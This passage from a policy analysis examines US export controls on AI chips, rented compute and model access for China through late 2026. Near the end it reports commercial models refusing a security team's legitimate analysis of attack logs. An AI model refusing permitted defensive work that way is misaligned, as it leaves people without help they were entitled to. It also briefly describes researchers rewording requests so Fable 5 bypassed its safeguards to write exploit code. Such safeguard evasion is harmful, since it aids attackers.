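Huang returned as chief executive on November 23 and testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Senators of both parties were hostile. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). By early December 2026, American companies could still apply to sell the H200, Nvidia had no plans to ship it, and Congress was discussing tighter controls.

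### Do sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that Chinese developers who use American chips will come to depend on them, while a ban gives companies such as Huawei a protected market in which to improve. He repeated this argument to Congress in December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia would profit from the sales, so his word alone is weak evidence. But the argument is plausible, because Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to report faults in Huawei's products and write software for them.

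The best evidence for Huang's view is that Chinese officials rationed the H200, considered tying purchases to Chinese chips, and steered companies toward domestic processors for running models. This suggests they thought imports would harm their own industry. But they also feared hidden vulnerabilities and another American ban, so the rationing does not prove that sales would have hurt Huawei.

Comments after the halt also support him. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst, said in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that companies planning to run models on the H200 would have to change their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in making American controls look futile. But Tencent and Alibaba executives told investors much the same, according to The Straits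 Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. They had little reason to exaggerate, since their companies would rather have Nvidia chips.

Those executives were reacting mainly to new American limits on renting chips abroad, which took effect two days after Nvidia announced the halt. Rented chips had supplied far more of China's computing power than licensed H200s had, so their comments are better evidence of the effects of losing access in general than of losing this sale.

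Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that China will develop its own chips whatever the United States does. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote in January 2026. He thinks Chinese chipmakers need many years to catch up, and that sales would only give China a large boost in the meantime. He has an interest in the outcome because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers. The word "addicted" came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. If dependence is the aim, it was unwise to say so where Chinese officials could hear it.

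The two sides disagree most about whether demand or production limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, every H200 that enters China may replace an order for a Huawei chip. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, H200s add to China's total compute without reducing Huawei's sales. The quantities are large enough to matter. By published 16-bit speed, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about 761,000 Ascend 910Cs, or over 40 percent of the 1.8 million Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis had expected China to make by the end of 2025.

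The evidence suggests that, in the short run, China had too few chips rather than too few buyers. Prices on the unofficial market had tripled. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that smuggled Nvidia chips provided 22 percent of China's AI computing power. Companies that pay smugglers' prices are unlikely to leave Huawei's chips unsold. With chips this scarce, most of the extra H200s would have added to China's compute, and some would have replaced smuggled chips.

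The long-run effect may be different, because software habits outlast chip shortages. The H200's published speed is only about 27 percent higher than that of Huawei's 910C, but CNA reports that Chinese chips had yet to match its capabilities and that it was especially useful for training in combination with Nvidia's software. A laboratory that keeps using Nvidia's software does not have to adapt its models to Huawei's. Some of that adaptation had already happened by November 2026, when Global Times reported that an open-source program for running models supported DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei chips.

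The Chinese government's July instructions would have kept most of the benefit of Nvidia's chips while avoiding most of the dependence on them. Companies could train models on scarce Nvidia chips and run them on Chinese ones, improving their AI while still giving domestic chipmakers orders. This is awkward for the United States because the sales would help China compete in AI without slowing its progress in chipmaking. It also suggests that a seller cannot decide alone how dependent a buyer will become, at least when the buyer's government controls imports.

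China's dependence on American chips is only useful to the United States if it can threaten to stop selling them. Louis-Vincent Gave, head of the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to that of a drug dealer who hooks a customer to get power over him. But cutting off sales weakens that power. Washington imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and said that summer that it would grant the licenses, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the H200. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, said the most important lesson for China was that it could not depend on the goodwill of American corporate leaders, and analysts expected the new curbs to turn domestic chips from a backup plan into a priority.

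### What China had started before 2022

China had policies to build up its own chip industry before it was denied AI chips, so denial cannot have caused those policies. The Chinese government published guidelines for developing the industry in June 2014 and set up its state chip fund that September, with about 139 billion yuan. In 2015 it announced Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed to make 70 percent of core components and materials at home within ten years.

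China took further measures after the United States began to cut off individual Chinese companies but before the 2022 controls. Washington restricted sales to the telecom company ZTE in 2018 and to Huawei in May 2019. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 chip that August, after years of development. In October 2019 the Chinese government added about 204 billion yuan to the fund, and in 2020 it offered chipmakers tax exemptions of up to ten years. The five-year plan of March 2021 made technological self-reliance a national priority.

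The fund's history suggests that the 2022 controls may have strengthened China's chipmaking effort, but the fund was already growing quickly before them. Its second round was 47 percent larger than the first. The third, which raised 344 billion yuan in May 2024, was 69 percent larger than the second.

There is no sign that offering China limited access to American chips weakened its effort to make its own. SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, raised its monthly capacity by about 10 percent in the year to September 2026, from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers. That year includes the whole H200 episode. But the figure covers every kind of chip that SMIC makes, and new factories take years to build, so it would hardly reflect a change in orders for AI chips in 2026.

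Orders changed more visibly than output. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules still let China buy. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list prices, more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended October 25. If Nvidia delivers the cards, they could take more business from Huawei than the H200 did, because companies can use weaker chips to run trained models. The Chinese government wanted to reserve that work for Chinese processors.

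## Renting compute to companies that may not buy chips

Chinese companies received few of the H200s that Washington offered them, but they rented American computing power from data centers outside China, often on newer chips than BIS would license for delivery to China. The Diffusion Rule restricted rented compute only for the largest training runs, and BIS never enforced it. In November 2026 BIS replaced the rule with a much lower limit on renting to Chinese customers.

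### What the owner of the chips can still do

The case for renting chips rather than selling them is that the supplier keeps some control after the deal. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) calls export controls on chips necessarily blunt, because a buyer can combine many small, harmless purchases into a large cluster. A cloud company already measures each customer's use for billing, so it can cap that use, and it can cut off service if a customer or its government becomes a concern.

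Cutting off a customer's access does not undo the work it has already done on the rented chips. A company that rents a cluster for three months to train a model can download the weights and run them on Chinese chips. The threat of a shut-off therefore deters a company that needs rented chips every day to serve its users much more than one that has just finished training.

An operator can tell from its billing records that a customer used 700 chips for a month, but it would have to look at the customer's programs or data to learn whether the chips ran a translation service or a weapons simulation. The operator earns money from the customer, so it has little reason to look unless a government requires it.

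In colocation, a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, while a tenant owns the chips and may rent them to others. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, said that such landlords may have little idea who ends up using the computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

### How the rental trade grew

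BIS's headquarters test of October 2023 covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China. The rule did not specify whether a data center in Malaysia that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company. Most of the industry assumed it was not. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the top ten importers of American AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but there was less reason to risk smuggling when Chinese customers could rent the chips in apparent compliance with the law.

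When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it discouraged renting without banning it. It said in a policy statement that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag", a sign that the chips might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) says that a foreign company training such models could be put on the Entity List, the US list of foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods. A seller that saw a red flag had to ask more questions, but could make the sale if the answers were satisfactory.

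Nobody has published a reliable count of how much compute Chinese companies rent. The Institute for Progress forecast that overseas rental would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Coverage of the same November rule cites the think tank's estimate of 22 percent for smuggled chips, about three times as high. Either the think tank expected smuggling to shrink quickly as a share or the two figures measure different things, so the rental forecast also calls for caution.

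Host governments may not know who the Chinese customers are. Malaysia's trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China when the American rule took effect, and most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that the largest cloud companies in Malaysia were mostly Western and used the capacity mainly for themselves. Chinese companies could still be renting a lot of capacity there, because the specialist firms that rent out AI chips are a different group.

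### Supervised rental, and the case against it

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require cloud companies to know their customers, as banks must. Under their scheme:

- The requirement would apply above a threshold in total computing operations, high enough to leave out ordinary customers. Cloud companies could work this out from the chip-hours on their bills, and the government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.
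- Providers would verify who their large customers were, look for fraud, keep records and report any that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.
- Providers would refuse large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, while other Chinese customers could keep renting under observation.

They opposed a complete ban on renting compute to China, which a House bill had proposed that July. They expected that under a ban, American cloud companies would lose market share while China concentrated on its own chips or found compute elsewhere. Renting would also keep foreign developers using American software and let the government learn early if someone was training an unusually large model.

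The main argument against supervised rental is that it still gives a rival compute. A Chinese laboratory that rents Blackwell chips in Johor can train a better model than it could at home, however carefully the provider checks its identity. Monitoring customers helps if the worry is a particular military user, but much less if the worry is that Chinese AI companies in general will catch up. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, has the broader worry. He welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

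Supervision is also easy to evade. A customer can split its order among several providers or rent through a company whose Chinese owner is hard to trace. Egan and Heim acknowledged the risk of order splitting and wanted providers to cooperate against it. But their plan focused on American cloud companies, which dominated the market in 2023, and Singaporean and Malaysian firms did much of the later renting. The United States is investigating whether one of them, Megaspeed, the company at the center of Jensen Huang's resignation, was used to get around the controls. Megaspeed denies that it was.

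In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to restrict remote access to controlled chips. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power, but the bill had not become law by late November.

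BIS went ahead with its new rule without the act. WilmerHale questions whether the agency has the authority for every part of the rule, because BIS had earlier advised that a cloud company ships nothing to its customers and so falls outside the export regulations. An operator that loses a license could raise this in court. If Congress passes the act, or adds similar language to a larger bill, most of that argument would no longer apply.

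### What the November 2026 rule covers

BIS avoided part of the legal problem by regulating the chip instead of the cloud service. A new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, requires a license to send AI chips to any data center outside the United States if the seller knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. Those companies' foreign subsidiaries count too, as in the 2023 headquarters test. The requirement also applies to American cloud companies' foreign data centers.

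The rule does not apply to data centers in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. A Chinese company can therefore still rent a large cluster in Virginia. This makes some sense, because American officials and courts have far more power over an operator there than over one in Johor.

The rule counts compute across "linked" data centers, which are separate sites that function as one by sharing work or resources. An operator cannot avoid the rule by putting 500 H100s in each of four buildings and connecting them, even if the connection is only digital.

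Suppose a Malaysian operator owns 5,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese games company. That is 9.5 million TPP, below the limit. It then rents another 200 to a startup from Singapore, which uses them to train a model for a Chinese carmaker. The rule counts the startup's chips too, because it covers compute provided "to or for" Chinese companies. The total is now

800 × 15,832 ≈ 12.7 million TPP,

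and the operator needs a license, although neither contract is large and one of the customers is not Chinese. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also wants to cover customers that provide finished models to Chinese companies, which could catch many more startups.

The operator needs a license even though it is not importing anything. BIS treats the change from a permitted to a restricted use as a transfer of the chips within the country, a kind of transfer the export regulations have long covered. This gives the United States some of the continuing control that Egan and Heim thought only renting allowed. But BIS has to find out about the change first, and it cannot switch off the chips.

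BIS relies mainly on sellers to find out who rents the chips. A company such as Dell must get information from a foreign data center about how it screens customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes the seller knows that the chips are for restricted use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule takes know-your-customer checks from the 2023 proposal, but the seller keeps the records and the government does not receive regular reports on large customers, so it may learn who the tenants are only during an investigation.

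Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data center owners to write audit and termination rights into their contracts, and lenders to check customer lists before financing a project. The lenders' checks could matter more than BIS inspections, because an owner who cannot borrow will not build the data center.

The rule exempts compute used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content, and must not generate anything new. This should help ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. Recommendation has little obvious military value, but the same chips could also train a language model, so the exemption depends on someone checking how they are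 used. The seller has to report the arrangement to BIS and describe its own checks. Katten points out that the rule contradicts itself. Its introduction implies that operators serving recommender systems will need a license after 90 days, while the regulation itself exempts them.

Data centers that were already providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to obtain a license, and applying by then isn't enough. BIS has not defined a "significant volume" of compute for these operators, though lawyers assume it means more than 12 million TPP. It also has not explained what happens to an operator whose application is still pending at the deadline, beyond a general warning about future export restrictions.

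BIS now claims that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered a data center in which a single Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the compute. It wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. National Law Review ridiculed the claim because few in the industry had understood the rule that way. The claim also makes the 12-million allowance less useful, since a small data center that rents 400 of its 600 H100s to one Chinese company is well under the new limit but over the 50 percent line.

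### What 758 H100s can do in 90 days

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. Among newer chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s exceed it. An operator can rent out three of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks without reaching the limit, but four would exceed it.

At full published speed, 758 H100s running for 90 days could perform

758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

This is about 6 percent of the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. At the published speed, the same cluster would need more than four years to reach that level, and real training runs are slower.

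A better guide to real performance is a model that somebody has trained on similar chips. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying its R1, gives 2.79 million chip-hours for the final training run. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. In 90 days, 758 H100s provide

758 × 24 × 90 ≈ 1.64 million chip-hours,

or 59 percent of what V3 needed. The cluster could therefore have trained V3 in about five months. That leaves out the experiments that came before the final run.

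DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. If the compute needed for a given ability has since halved every eight months, the rate that Egan cited in 2025, a company could have trained an equally good model on 758 H100s in about three weeks by November 2026. So an unlicensed Chinese customer can still train a respectable model, but not a leading one, which takes tens of thousands of newer chips. It would also struggle to run the many experiments that leading laboratories use to improve their methods.

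The limit is looser for running models than for training them. Training one large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, so the sites involved would count as linked, but running a finished model doesn't require this. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unrelated data centers, 7,000 in all, and serve different products from each. The rules would allow this only if the sites shared no work and the company used no more than half of the compute at any of them.

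### A small allowance with a license process attached

As written, § 744.24 sets up graded access to rented compute. Chinese companies can rent a modest amount of compute without a license, any amount for recommendation systems, and larger amounts if BIS approves. BIS reviews applications case by case, which Legal 500 interprets as openness to granting them. Direct sales of the best chips to Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial.

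The allowance is tiny compared with the trade that BIS wanted to control. If half of the 628 megawatts that Harithas expected ByteDance to lease in Malaysia ran Blackwell chips, at 1,200 watts each, the company would be leasing about 260,000 of them, nearly 800 times the limit. Some of that capacity may qualify for the recommender exemption. The rest needs a license, and BIS has not explained which factors it will consider when deciding whether to grant one.

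The rule therefore works as denial with a small allowance until BIS grants some large licenses. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of how it would decide. The first decisions on existing data centers, due by mid-February, will be the best evidence. If BIS approves several large Chinese tenants on condition that the operator monitors their use, the policy will resemble what Egan and Heim wanted. If it refuses them all, the rule will mainly be a ban with room for startups and research groups.

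The rental limit is oddly strict compared with the H200 policy. Washington had cleared individual Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, which is 99 times the processing power each could rent abroad without a license. The purchased chips would have been in China, where no American could switch them off. The difference is partly because the rented chips could be Blackwells, which BIS would not license for sale to China. But BIS could have capped the quality of rented chips and allowed more of them. Different officials also made the two decisions. BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which suggests to WilmerHale that the government was divided over it.

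### New licenses for five countries

The second part of the rule covers chip shipments rather than rentals. BIS now requires a license for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. It reviews applications case by case, considering how well each country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with BIS. Buyers whose ultimate parent is American need no license, but the seller must report each shipment by the first business day of the next month, including the number of chips and their final destination.

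A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the default for each group of countries. Combined with the terms for the five, it gives this picture:

| Destination of AI chips | License needed | BIS's default |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other embargoed countries | Yes | Denial, except case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China and Macau |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer is American-owned | Case by case |
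| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless all users are on the approved list | Approval |
| Other countries on older licensing lists | Yes | Approval |
| Everywhere else | No, unless the data center serves Chinese companies above the limit | None |

Singapore, a close American security partner, now has a less favorable default than the countries on the older licensing lists. The United Arab Emirates, whose approved buyers kept their exemption, is in a much better position than any of the five.

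The terms for the five favor American cloud companies, much as universal validation did under the Diffusion Rule. Microsoft, unlike a Malaysian competitor, can bring chips to Kuala Lumpur without waiting for a license. The rule doesn't cap any country's total, however, so a government that convinces BIS that its controls are adequate could in principle get as many chips as its companies want.

Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, according to a CIMB Bank analysis in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Data center and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Yet CIMB's worst case, six months of disruption and a delay to a quarter of construction, would cut economic growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points. Imported chips and servers make up much of a data center's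 cost, which is one reason a data center boom may add less to the host's economy than the investment figures suggest.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply with the US chip rules and said the rules would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also asked Washington to clarify the terms on serving third parties, promised to notify all 117 approved data center projects, and planned a law requiring operators to disclose their controlled chips. But he wanted evidence before accusing any tenant of re-exporting chips.

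The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim limited this cooperation on December 1, accepting the rule for American companies but rejecting restrictions on investors from elsewhere. The American position is nearly the reverse, as it exempts American buyers from the new license and is meant to catch the others. Malaysia cannot force BIS to license chips for a Chinese-owned data center, but it can let one open with Huawei processors.

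Besides adding countries to the five, the Commerce Department could impose import restrictions in response to governments that tolerate evasion, The Vanguard USA (2026) reports.

A third part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and have them made abroad. BIS narrowed the ways a foreign factory can treat such chips as uncontrolled, and required a license for advanced AI chips whose designer it has not approved or authorized. Holland & Knight warns that this also disrupts designers in Israel, who cannot qualify for automatic authorization and must be approved individually.

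### Beijing's response

China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion". Both ministries said Washington was interfering in trade between China and other countries, a complaint that also appeals to governments in Southeast Asia.

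On November 24, a week after the threat, China took the milder step of extending a suspension of its controls on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and military equipment. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, so it could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire three days later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch", the Hindustan Times reported.

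Beijing had reasons to be patient even if the rule harms China, including a leadership congress in 2027 and President Trump's open support for selling it chips. During his visit to Shenzhen, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China also had little to retaliate against yet, because existing tenants could keep their rented chips until February.

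## Offering rivals the models and withholding the chips

The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent, because they can use it to train their own models. A supplier could avoid that problem by selling only API access to finished models. A rival's hospitals, banks and software companies would get much of the benefit of advanced AI. The supplier would keep the chips and the weights, and could close the accounts if relations broke down.

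### The case for selling answers

Analysts have written more about restricting access to models than about offering it to a rival. One of the closest proposals to such an offer is *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House. It argues that chips will not be a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their methods and the grey market is growing faster than enforcement. It wants the United States and its partners to control AI at several layers, including inference, when a trained model answers requests. With a formal system of such controls, a government could open access to some Chinese users and close it to others.

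The rest of the reasoning comes from work on friendlier countries, such as Egan's argument that access to useful applications would reduce their demand for their own top-end data centers. If Chinese companies could likewise buy access to good models, their government might gain less from rushing to develop domestic ones, at least for ordinary commercial uses. The supplier would also earn revenue and, unlike the seller of an H200, keep control, because API customers depend on it for every request.

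The effect on chips is harder to predict. A Chinese company that bought a model's answers would need fewer chips to serve its own customers, because the supplier's processors would do the computing. Huawei could lose orders, slowing China's chip industry a little, but the buyer could use the chips it saved for training, which might help China's AI laboratories.

### What the customer does not get

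An API customer pays for a model's answers, usually by the amount of text processed. It cannot copy the model, study its weights or keep using it after the contract ends. It also gets no general computing capacity, so it cannot train its own model on the supplier's machines unless it rents chips separately.

The supplier can also see what its customers are doing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's idea that a state at the hub of a global network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch the traffic (the panopticon effect). An American API could let Washington do both. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it kept customers' data for 30 days to help it find misuse. A Chinese aircraft maker would probably not send its designs to a service on those terms.

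The supplier also decides which requests the model will refuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the aftermath of a July 2026 break-in by an autonomous agent at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team tried to use advanced models behind commercial APIs to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused, apparently because their safeguards treated the attack code as an attempt to do harm. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

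The greatest weakness of this approach is that the customer has no assurance of continued access. The American government does not accept that risk for its own important systems. Commey reports that a national security memorandum of June 2026 told agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially changing systems the agencies rely on for their missions. China's government would presumably want the same protection. API access could therefore satisfy a Chinese retailer or translation company, but it would do little for the military planners and AI laboratories that the controls are meant to keep from getting chips.

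### Developers that refuse the business

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, have chosen not to sell to China. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers there that it would block their API traffic from July 9, explaining only that China was not among the places where it offered the service.

Anthropic already refused customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that were more than 50 percent owned by companies based in China or another unsupported country. It said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to improve their own. The ownership test works much like the headquarters test that BIS applied to chips in 2023.

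Export law alone does not explain why the two companies turned customers away. BIS's old advice that cloud services fall outside the export regulations also covered remote use of software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A government that wanted to offer China model access would therefore have to persuade the companies to take those customers, or find others that would.

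Beijing would have to agree as well. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, companies that serve the public must meet requirements on content, data, privacy and labeling. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. An American developer might refuse the content rules, and Chinese officials could use the assessment to keep it out, much as they used import approvals to ration the H200.

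### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, makes it harder for a supplier to sell answers while keeping the model to itself. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it takes a massive number of questions, and the weaker model learns from the answers to respond as the stronger one does. The weaker model's developer never sees the stronger model's weights and will not reproduce the whole model, but it gets worked examples that would have been expensive to produce any other way.

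American developers have complained about this for some time, and in February 2026 Anthropic put numbers on its complaint. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That works out at

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account.

A busy programmer could send that many requests in a few weeks, so a provider checking one account at a time could easily miss the pattern. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

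If the figures are roughly right, they weaken the case for a ban as well as the case for open sales. Anthropic was already refusing Chinese customers, and the accounts got through anyway. If sales were lawful, a provider could ask Chinese customers who they were and limit how much each could buy. But any Chinese laboratory could then buy some of the model's answers, and could split a larger order among several customers, as it could with rented chips.

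A laboratory whose account is closed also keeps the answers it collected and the model it trained on them, just as a tenant keeps the weights it trained on a rented cluster. Chip controls still limit the damage, because the laboratory needs chips to train its copy and run it for users. Since the answers are only as good as the model that wrote them, distillation probably helps a laboratory follow the leader more than overtake it.

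### Competing with free models

A rival does not have to accept an API on the supplier's terms if it can download a similar model. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and American companies publish some too. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, and the larger one runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The American government supports open-weight models in its AI Action Plan.

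The paid models are still better than open-weight ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight systems performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If other fields resemble cybersecurity, an API supplier has about half a year of advantage to sell.

A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows what half a year can mean. They tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, against the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

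| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software flaws exploited well enough to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average for the best |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary API customers would get a more restricted service, so the comparison overstates what the API offers them for this kind of work. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

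Price also favors the open models. AISI estimated that a test run of 100 million tokens (fragments of words) would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The estimates use advertised prices, and the cheapest model was not necessarily as good as the others. But for a routine task that any of them could do, a Chinese company would have little reason to pay about 70 times as much for a service that a foreign government could switch off.

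Running an open-weight model still requires chips. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on a system of at least 64 accelerators, which most hospitals and small companies could not run themselves, so they would have to use somebody else's servers. Chinese cloud companies can provide those, but the chip shortage limits how many customers they can serve. The American offer would be worth most to China if chips stayed scarce and American models pulled further ahead, but Washington would then also have the strongest reasons to keep its models away from a rival.

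### A model of who gets delayed

Commey, whose account of the Hugging Face incident appears above, built a mathematical model to compare ways of releasing a powerful AI system that could be used for both attack and defense. He starts after a laboratory has trained the system and gives it four options:

- Controlled access, in which users reach the system through the developer's servers.
- A period in which only selected defenders have it, followed by publication of the weights.
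- Immediate publication of the weights with safeguards, which skilled users can remove.
- Immediate publication with few restrictions.

Three groups respond. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute if they cannot get the original. Opportunistic attackers mostly cannot, and they become more numerous when access is easy. Defenders are spread over many organizations, some of which also have trouble finding substitutes. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each have a constant chance per year, λ, of building, stealing, distilling or downloading an adequate substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years.

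Publication helps a group only if it would not have found a substitute anyway. If q is the usefulness of the system to the group, the expected gain from immediate publication after t years is

gain = q × e^(−λt).

In his baseline, attackers have a λ of 0.95, which means an average wait of about 13 months for a substitute, and defenders have a λ of 0.70, or about 17 months. If the system is equally useful to both (q = 1), publication adds e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 to the attackers after one year and e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50 to the defenders, so withholding it hurts the defenders more. The result reverses if the defenders find substitutes faster than the attackers, and it can also reverse if the system is much more useful for attack.

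Publication may not be the better policy even when defenders gain more. Commey also counts the harm done by opportunistic attackers, the benefits of wide use, and the disadvantage of being unable to recall published weights. He then calculates which policy gives the highest total welfare under the baseline assumptions and under 2,048 other combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it was best |
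|---|---:|---:|
| Defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Publication with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Controlled access, the option closest to an API, did best where opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes. It was the best option in 38.2 percent of combinations in the quarter of the range with the most misuse and in 2.5 percent in the quarter with the least. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3 percent when he widened the ranges and fell to 7.7 percent when he narrowed them.

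The result matters for policy toward China because China is the clearest example of a sophisticated actor with substitutes. Commey argues that if a state already has an adequate model, withholding another leaves its abilities unchanged and may deprive defenders at home. Withholding is then worthwhile only if the harm it prevents from other users exceeds what the defenders lose. He did not study whether a state would race harder if refused access, since his analysis begins after the laboratory has finished its work.

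### The June 2026 license letter

Washington has already shown how quickly it can end access to a model, although its action affected allies and American users as well as rivals. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it provided either version to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

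Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

Amazon researchers had found the flaw. They worded requests in a way that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official calling the controls "a last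 resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

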